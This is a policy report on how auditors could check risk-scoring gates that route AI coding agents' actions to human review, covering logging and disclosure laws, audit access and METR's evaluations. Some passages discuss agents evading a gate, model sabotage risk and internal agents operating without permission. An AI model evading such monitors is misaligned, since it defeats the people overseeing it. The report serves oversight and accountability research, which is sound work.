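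Satta Chiris and Mishra concede that language models alone cannot evaluate risk reliably or accountably in most contexts, and they leave open how well AURA's memory will work on new tasks. AURA reuses the old score from this memory when an action exactly matches an earlier one, so the audit record should note whether a score is new. AURA can also stop asking users who have consistently approved similar actions, though their approvals may only reflect habit.

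*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a format that describes the agent instead of its individual decisions. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, to cover what an agent is allowed to do. The entries include the agent's tools, passwords, memory, level of autonomy, approval rules and logs. A company can keep the agent's instructions secret and record a fingerprint of them, which changes whenever the instructions do.

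They filled in the format for 13 open-source agents and checked whether it gave a reviewer the information needed to notice each of 52 risk scenarios. They then made 33 changes to the entries, such as adding a tool or removing an approval rule, and their software identified all 33. This was an easy test, because every change was to a field that the software compares. The software could not have detected a tool that nobody declared. The agents' own logs are more worrying, because even coding agents, which had the best average score for whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident, scored only 34.6 out of 100.

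The paper also compares two ways of calculating an agent's overall risk from the same entries. The rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean an identical order). But the two methods gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46% of the time. Such a label is not very informative until someone has matched it to a rate of harm. Dutta and Moharir say their format is not a safety certificate and depends on accurate declarations.

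An auditor could use the two proposals together. AgentRiskBOM could show that on November 10 an agent gained the power to delete shared files, and decision records could show whether the gate's scores were still accurate afterwards. But neither proposal requires recording the later outcome or the sampling probability, and an auditor needs both to estimate calibration.

### The EU's logging duty

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The requirement applies from December 2, 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A coding agent would usually fall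 outside both groups.

Article 12 sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They do not have to include a risk score, a threshold or an outcome.

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail, and a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply with the law. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft standard on logging from the European standards body CEN, went out for comment in May 2026. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was working, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market. That would help an auditor who suspects that a company tested one gate and sold another. But the draft lets the provider decide how much traceability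 its system needs, subject to conditions. For example, if a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm.

The European draft relies on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the international draft covers errors, automated monitoring and human interventions. It includes a sample data structure but does not require a particular one, so two companies could both follow the draft and produce logs that an auditor can't combine. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors can also miss failures in how people and AI systems divide the work. In graded oversight, an auditor would want to know whether the reviewer understood the request, as well as whether someone clicked "approve".

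*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) notes that neither draft was final in June 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard under the Act, on quality management, had become official. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because standards were late.

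### Credit-rating histories

Regulators in other fields have required common formats for years. In the United States, credit-rating agencies such as Moody's must publish their rating histories for free in a machine-readable format. They can wait a year after each change if the borrower paid for the rating, and two years otherwise. They must describe their methods in general terms but can keep some details private.

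The first version of this rule did not work well. In 2010, the Government Accountability Office found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had not specified which fields rating agencies had to publish, and that outsiders often couldn't reconstruct complete histories from the files. The SEC later listed the required fields, including the reason an agency stopped rating a debt, which separates borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid.

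A researcher with records of ratings and defaults can check whether a grade means the same thing across types of debt. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and John Hund did this in 2017 using Moody's records going back to 1980, without needing Moody's full method. They found that municipal bonds defaulted less often than corporate bonds with the same rating, while structured products, which bundle many loans together, defaulted more often.

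### Europe's database of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain each decision to remove or restrict a user's content and send the explanation to a public database. Earlier transparency reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the change revolutionary because outsiders had known little about individual decisions.

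Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the records with each other and with the platforms' own transparency reports, and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. They also blame the database's design, which did not always suit what platforms had to report. Even an honest company can submit false entries if the list of categories is badly chosen.

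Another problem is that an auditor who pooled records from many AI gates would learn mainly about the busiest one. Trujillo and colleagues similarly point out that TikTok supplied more than 60% of the data in an earlier study of the database, so that study's combined model of automated moderation mostly described TikTok.

Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, looked more closely at Instagram. Its first DSA transparency report gave a total of 76.3 million removals, but the listed categories added up to only 4.9 million. The second report listed 29.6 million spam removals separately, and the gap fell to 1.4 million. Much of the first gap may therefore have been spam rather than an error, but a reader of the first report could not have known that. They also found major discrepancies between Instagram's second and third reports and the database. They treat such mismatches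 as possible signs of misreporting that a regulator can investigate.

Even if the database were perfectly consistent, nobody could calculate a false-negative rate from it, because it covers the content that platforms acted against, not the harmful posts they missed. Researchers also couldn't judge whether a removal was right, because the database doesn't contain the posts themselves. An AI company that published records only of blocked actions would leave the same two gaps.

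### New York City's hiring law

New York City went further and prescribed the measure as well as the format. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. As *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains, employers must publish a summary with an impact ratio for each group, and fines start at $500. The ratio is:

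impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

For tools that give scores, the city replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this measure can miss bias elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. Fifty men and 50 women score 40, the other men score 90, and the other women score 70. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score at least 80, it will interview 50 men and no women.

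The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool and interpret the evidence. Outsiders also can't repeat the calculation from the published summary. *Pramana* (2026), which proposes a record for each decision, notes that auditors of a black-box hiring tool must currently reconstruct candidates' scores from logs.

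The larger problem was that few employers published anything. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does.

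In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement. The responsible agency had received two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters did not reach the agency. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. An employer's absence from the public record may therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, thinks the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law.

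### Complete and true entries

Common formats have been most useful where a company couldn't choose which cases to report and outsiders could check the results. Credit ratings come closest to meeting both conditions, because investors know which debts an agency has rated and which borrowers defaulted. By contrast, employers in New York could avoid publishing anything by deciding that the law didn't apply to them.

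A gate for AI agents falls in between. The company that owns it usually writes the log and labels the actions, but its customers may have their own records of what the agents did. If those records show 103,000 actions and the company's file contains 100,000, the auditor knows that 3,000 are unaccounted for. They may be duplicates or actions that never went through the gate. Without a common definition of an action, the auditor could not compare the two counts.

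### Does a fixed measure invite gaming?

A company that knows how it will be judged can improve its result without improving its system. Suppose a regulator limits the share of low-scoring actions that turn out to be unauthorised. At the invented gate, 285 of the 95,000 low-scoring actions are unauthorised, or 0.3%. If the company starts logging each harmless action as ten smaller ones, the rate falls to 0.03%, but the same 285 unauthorised actions still run unchecked.

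A score's design can block some tricks of this sort. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for ranking a bank's AI agents by risk:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the harm an agent could do (from 1 to 10), A is its autonomy (from 1 to 5), and T reflects its tools and is capped at 20. The middle tier starts at 15.2, and the cap means tools can add at most 8 points. An agent with 60 harmless search tools therefore stays in the lowest tier, whereas a simple sum would have ranked it among the riskiest.

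But the cap doesn't protect the inputs that people choose. In the paper's simulation, an agent that reports on a bank's capital scores 29.0, which puts it in the strictest tier, starting at 28.5. If the bank rated the agent's potential harm at 9 instead of 10, the score would be 26.6 and the agent would move down a tier. Under the paper's method, the business unit chooses that rating and a senior risk officer approves it, and both work for the bank.

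A better answer to the objection is to standardise the records instead of relying on a single measure. From the eight fields, an auditor can calculate the number and rate of unauthorised actions, the share that escaped review, and the results for each kind of action. Splitting harmless actions into smaller ones lowers the rate but leaves the number of unauthorised actions at 285. The regulator should still fix a few main measures in advance and let the auditor add others that the company can't predict. New York did nearly the opposite by prescribing one ratio and publishing only a summary.

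Having several measures doesn't help if the labels are wrong, because all the measures depend on the same count of unauthorised actions. If the company's reviewers label half of the 285 unauthorised actions as authorised, every measure improves. To catch this, the auditor would have to give a random sample of the original actions to reviewers the company doesn't employ.

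## What do model documentation rules disclose?

An auditor can use decision records to see how a score performed, but also needs to know what the company designed the score to predict and how the company tested it. Companies record this in model documentation. Some of this documentation is public, some goes only to customers or authorities, and developers can often remove trade secrets from what they publish. None of the main rules requires a developer to publish how often a gate for AI agents lets harmful actions through.

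### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposes that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each trained model. The card has nine sections, which cover the model's intended use, training data, test data, and results, among other things. The results should be broken down by group, because a good average can hide poor performance for some people.

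One of the two sample cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card gave false-positive and false-negative rates for younger and older men and women at a stated threshold of 0.5. With a similar card for an agent's gate, an auditor could answer several questions without seeing the formula.

Model cards are voluntary, and developers leave a lot out. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a substantial gap between published cards and the original proposal. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, while the evaluation and limitations sections were among the most neglected. The study also found that adding a detailed card had a moderate effect on downloads, which gives developers a reason to write cards, though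 not necessarily to include bad results.

### The US label for health software

The closest precedent for documenting a secret risk score comes from American hospitals. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health records software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% had it in 2021, according to ONC's proposal in the Federal Register (2025). In December 2023, ONC finalised what *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in electronic health records.

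From January 2025, developers had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the list, which covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer would maintain it. The developer also had to report validity and fairness results on data from the same source as the training data, and on outside data if it had any. For outside testing, it had to name the tester and describe the patients.

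A hospital could have learned from a label like this that a score predicted medical costs rather than illness, or that only the vendor had tested a sepsis model. The 31 attributes did not include the formula. But a developer with no results from outside data only had to mark them as unavailable. ONC also did not prescribe a measure of validity, so one developer could report an AUC and another a sensitivity, which a hospital could not compare.

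The label was for users of the software, not the public. In its December 2025 proposal to abolish the label, ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use it. ONC added that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed an attribute.

That is weak evidence that nobody used the federal label. The requirement was less than a year old, and hospitals don't normally publish which screens their staff open. But the reply from the California Department of Justice (2026) gives no count of uses either. It cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The coalition also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. Both facts show demand for documentation, but neither shows that anyone used the federal label.

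The letter's best evidence comes from the department's own inquiry into hospitals, which began in August 2022. Many hospitals had relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased, and they reported that important information was hidden behind "proprietary walls". Some of these answers may predate the label, so they show the problem the label was meant to solve but not whether it worked.

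ONC's final rule was published on October 28, 2026, and takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The agency had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. It removed 14, but still dropped the label. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also no longer have to meet the programme's requirements for managing these tools' risks. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it does not show what the label cost.

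A large majority of commenters opposed removing the label, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that its real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not clinicians on a ward. A hospital can still demand the 31 attributes in its contract with a vendor. But a small hospital has less bargaining power than a federal agency, and each contract may define the attributes differently.

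### Documents for EU authorities

Under the EU AI Act, the company that provides a high-risk system must write technical documentation before selling it. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's general logic, what the company designed it to optimise, the training and test data, its accuracy for particular groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and later changes. The company must keep the file for ten years and give it to national authorities on request. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, the company assesses its own compliance, so it can sell the system before any outsider has read the file.

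Customers get shorter instructions for use, which must include the system's level of accuracy. For most of the listed uses, these instructions will also appear in a public EU database. This year's postponement also covers these duties, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, so they start in December 2027 and August 2028, the same dates as the logging duty.

Article 78, which has applied since August 2025, requires authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect confidential business information, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only what they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The duty of confidentiality has exceptions, for example for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. A company therefore can't refuse to give an authority its documentation by calling the formula a trade secret,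 but the authority generally can't pass the formula on.

Separate rules have applied to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind coding agents, since August 2025. Annex XI lists what the developer must document for the authorities, including the model's design, training process, data and energy use. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must add its evaluation results. Annex XII lists the information the developer must give to companies that build products on its model, including the model's permitted uses and the type and origin of its training data. Developers may protect trade secrets when they share this information. Free and open-source models are exempt from both lists unless they pose systemic risk.

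If a company builds its gate on another developer's language model, the information listed in Annex XII would help it understand the model's abilities and limits. That information need not include how often the model mistakes an unauthorised action for a harmless one, so the company would have to measure that itself.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its Model Documentation Form is a template for the information in both annexes. The form marks each item with its intended readers: the European Commission's AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Developers that sign agree to keep old versions of the form for ten years. The code encourages them to consider publishing the information but does not require it.

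Before releasing a model, signatories whose models pose systemic risk also write a safety and security report that explains why they consider the risks acceptable and how they reduce them. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information from it. When the code opened for signature, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

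A safety report concerns large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It could describe a gate for AI agents, since a gate is one way to reduce risk, but it might not mention a gate that often let agents delete users' folders.

The AI Office sees most of this material only if it asks for it. Its full enforcement role began on August 2, 2026, according to HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*. Information reserved for authorities protects the public only if they read it and understand it well enough to notice problems.

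### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on publication. It covers developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the main duties. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services.

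The report on a new model covers basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. The law firm ZwillGen notes that large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. A model card can meet these requirements if it contains the same information. The assessments sent to the Office of Emergency Services concern risks from the developer's own use of its models and are exempt from California's public records law.

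Developers can redact published documents as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the purpose of the redaction allows, and keep the original for five years. The developer of the invented gate might write, "We have removed the scores at which a person reviews an agent's action, because an attacker could use them to avoid review." A reader would learn that the thresholds exist and could judge the reason for hiding them, but could not tell whether the developer had raised them to spend less on reviewers.

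New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the governor signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law. The amended act allows only "necessary" redactions. The law firm Davis Polk reports that large developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the department agrees to another schedule. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

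That risk directly affects graded oversight, because a developer that lets agents write its own code needs a gate the agents can't evade. But both states' rules are concerned with catastrophes. California's definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could therefore comply fully without reporting how its gate handles ordinary unauthorised actions.

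### What an auditor of a gate would get

The table shows who would receive each of six facts about a gate if each set of rules applied to it, though the health rule and the EU's high-risk rules usually wouldn't cover a coding agent's gate. "Absent" means the rules don't require disclosure of the fact, but a developer may volunteer it.

| Fact | US health rule, until December 28, 2026 | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California and New York |
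|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome definition | Customers only | Authorities only | Authorities only | Absent |
| Error rates by tier | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Test population | Customers only | Authorities only | Authorities only | Absent |
| Thresholds | Absent | Authorities only | Absent | Absent |
| Change history | Absent | Authorities only | Authorities only | Absent |
| Share of cases never scored | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

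No entry in the table is "public", although some related information is. California's large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's abilities are dangerous and explain major changes to their frameworks. Neither duty covers the scores at which a gate sends an action to a person. The EU entry for thresholds is also uncertain, because Annex IV does not name them. An authority would have to treat them as part of the system's design or its human oversight.

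The missing error rates matter most. An overall accuracy figure, which the EU will require for high-risk systems, can't replace them. The invented gate flags 5,000 of 100,000 actions. It flags 380 of the 665 unauthorised actions and passes 94,715 harmless ones, so it classifies 95.1% of all actions correctly. A gate that flagged nothing would classify 99.3% correctly, because unauthorised actions are so rare. The company could truthfully report 95.1% accuracy without disclosing that 43% of unauthorised actions ran without review.

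The last row matters even if a developer reports its error rates honestly, because those rates may leave out actions that skip the gate. Per-decision logs could fill this gap if they include the actions that received no score.

Some developers disclose more than these rules require. Anthropic published error rates for its auto mode, the reasons behind its design and the kinds of action it never reviews. But this disclosure is voluntary, so a developer can stop publishing when the results get worse.

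### How much do developers disclose?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual comparison, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may be because the index added questions and scored several companies for the first time.

The companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often didn't describe their methods in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

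The index also identifies poor reporting of train-test overlap, the use of the same examples to train and test a model. Suppose a gate misses 20% of new unauthorised actions but none of those in its training data. If 30% of the unauthorised actions in the test set came from the training data, the measured false-negative rate would be 0.7 × 20%, or 14%. Even if the documentation reported this figure correctly, more unauthorised actions would get through than customers expected.

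### Is the documentation accurate?

The index mainly measures whether companies disclose information, not whether it is true. Evidence on accuracy is much scarcer, and it is mixed. Epic's published figures for its first sepsis model were far better than those researchers at the University of Michigan measured, while its range for the second version was close to what four health systems found. In both cases, hospitals learned whether the figures were right because outsiders had patient records to check them against.

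Regulators may also punish companies for inaccurate documentation. The California Department of Justice cites a settlement between Texas's attorney general and Pieces Technologies, a health AI company, over false claims about its products. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 for software that summarises patients' records. Texas alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong, and the company denied wrongdoing. Such a low rate is hard to support. Under the clean-sample rule from earlier, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000.

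SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to be careful, but it could also encourage vague claims, because "our gate substantially reduces risk" is harder to disprove than a published false-negative rate of 18%.

Operating records from Medicare's trial of using AI to decide whether to approve treatments in advance show outsiders how much human reviewers changed the results. A model card written before the trial could not have shown this. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after human review, according to records described by Nonalgorithmic. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This is not necessarily an error rate, because the AI may have been designed to leave doubtful cases to people. The records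 also don't show how many of the AI's own approvals were mistakes.

### The case for redaction

Developers have good reasons to redact some documentation. Publication can help rivals copy a gate and attackers evade it. It could also make a company less willing to look for its own failures, if competitors and lawyers might see every test it ran. In the health case, ONC added that the label imposed costs on certified developers but not on other technology companies selling similar tools to hospitals.

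Critics reply that these problems justify better rules rather than less information. The California Department of Justice argues that if clinicians found the labels hard to use, ONC should have revised them. Uneven coverage is as much a reason to extend a duty to other companies as to abolish it. For a gate, a developer could publish error rates by tier and confidentially give an auditor a list of missed actions.

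The critics' stronger objection is that the developer decides what is "necessary" to redact. A developer can cite the same legal ground to remove a threshold that an attacker could exploit or one that would embarrass the company, and the public sees only the stated reason. The EU's approach avoids this when an authority receives the full text. In California, SB 53 requires developers to keep the original for five years but does not provide for routine comparison with the published version. An improper redaction is therefore likely to go unnoticed unless a whistleblower reports it or the attorney general investigates.

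## On what terms can auditors see confidential material?

An auditor who reads a developer's unredacted documents can tell whether the developer redacted a trade secret or an embarrassing fact. What the public then learns depends on who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, who controls publication, and what happens after a bad finding.

Suppose an auditor wants to report that the gate in the invented example lets 285 unauthorised actions a month run unchecked, three times the company's prediction. If the company can veto the report, its customers may never hear about them. If it can remove only trade secrets, the number should stay in, because a rival can't copy a gate from its error rate. And if the company never let the auditor label low-scoring actions, the auditor can't calculate the number at all.

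### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. A level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an audit could reach a high level even if it found that the company's safeguards were very poor.

| Level | Access | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
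|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents and staff interviews | Months, $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
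| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, detailed logs, training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years, up to several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Continuous, up to several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

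The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, the paper recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible.

The independence requirements also rise with each level. An AAL-1 auditor makes standard disclosures about conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds a waiting period for people who move between the auditor and the company, and the auditor must not rely too heavily on one client. At AAL-3, someone other than the company pays the auditor, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports.

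The invented gate shows how much the level can matter. Suppose the company was short of reviewers and raised its upper threshold for two weeks out of 24. An AAL-1 auditor would largely have to accept the company's statement that the threshold never changed. An AAL-2 auditor who received complete logs for four weeks picked at random would have only a 31% chance of seeing at least one of those two weeks. An AAL-3 auditor could read the logs for all 24 weeks.

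A full history of changes to the threshold would also cover all 24 weeks, and might be a single page. The levels suit an audit of a whole company, so they combine kinds of access that an audit of a gate could separate. O'Neil, who argues that auditors can manage without white-box access, relies on complete historical records. An auditor of a gate could likewise ask for the detailed logs of AAL-3 but not for any model's weights.

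### What METR saw at Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic concluded in a report that there was a very low risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging the company's work or other important work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the conclusion but disputes some of the reasoning. It also describes what METR could see and publish.

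METR read both the unredacted and redacted versions of the report. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted draft of an internal team's review, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR then asked for more detail on several points, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic staff answered some questions in writing and others on calls.

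METR published the questions in its "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, but could not publish Anthropic's answers. Readers therefore know what METR wanted confirmed but have to trust its judgement of the answers.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which it said were meant to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR considered their scope, whether it agreed with those reasons, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any were relevant to its disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small, concerning details such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data, and it accepted both reasons.

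The public version marks each redaction where it occurs. METR vouched for this, so readers have some assurance that Anthropic did not silently change other passages. According to METR, the only redactions material to its assessment were an estimate of how much more computing power Anthropic had effectively used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the final report disclosed that Anthropic had shared this information with METR, without revealing the information itself.

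California's SB 53 provides no routine check on whether a developer's redactions are justified. Anthropic took part in METR's review voluntarily and decided what to redact, and METR could only comment.

### One public report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of confidential information about how it used and supervised the models.

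METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which did not need their approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. In some earlier arrangements, METR needed a company's approval to publish.

A company that can't edit a report can still influence it by withholding permission to publish the facts behind it. METR could write whatever conclusion it believed, but it might have had to leave out the evidence. It mentioned a redaction in the public report only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, which it calls a subjective judgement. The 2025 review showed where every redaction was, while METR had more control over the text of the 2026 report. An auditor could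 reasonably ask for both that control and disclosure of where every redaction is.

Until it approved the use of its confidential information, any company could also leave the project without public notice. This may have made companies more willing to join, but it could make the published results look too good. Suppose three of the eight companies in a similar project have poor safeguards. If two of those three withdraw, the report covers six companies, only one of which has poor safeguards. Readers also can't tell from a list of four participants whether a fifth joined and left.

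METR says, with unusual frankness, that its reliance on good working relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weakly supported claims is often good practice, but METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a customer choosing between their products would want. METR stands by its conclusions.

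### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Some evaluators now work inside AI companies and have much closer access than outsiders who only send queries. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

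*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict limits on publication until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. For firms new to its models, it reserves the right to check and approve reports until the firms know the models better. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over entire reports, but that it normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

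Reuters relied partly on anonymous sources, and the companies' positions changed within days, so the episode is weak evidence about the final terms evaluators got. It is stronger evidence that a promise of independence can leave important terms unsettled. For example, a company could let an auditor publish every key finding but remove the evidence readers need to judge those findings. Anthropic's exception for new firms also gives it the most control over evaluators whose independence the public has had little chance to assess.

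A third person told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. The invented gate has the same overlap. If its formula ignores commands written in an unusual programming language, that fact is part of the formula, but it is also a serious safety problem and could help an attacker.

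Auditors can often avoid the overlap by reporting the effect of a secret instead of the secret itself. For example, an auditor could write that the company raised its upper threshold in October, and that the number of actions reaching a person fell from 500 to 250 a month. A reader would learn what went wrong without learning either threshold. This doesn't work for the unusual programming language, because even a vague description might tell attackers where to look. The auditor could report that problem to the company and publish after a repair or a fixed delay. Security researchers have long worked this way. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a software flaw before it publishes the details.

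### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on controls for frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company has internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
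3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord is voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

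Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports the dates the companies agreed on in early December. By December 31, 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form its internal team, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board reviews by then too. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

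An auditor hired on time may therefore start work a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against. The auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, but if it helped write the standards, it would later be assessing its own advice.

Under the accord, the external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. This could help, because directors can order changes that an outsider can only recommend. But the four layers do not include publication, so a company could keep its commitments without telling customers what the auditor found. The accord also covers the controls on a company's models in general, which could include a gate for agents, but an auditor might never test whether the gate's scores match the risk.

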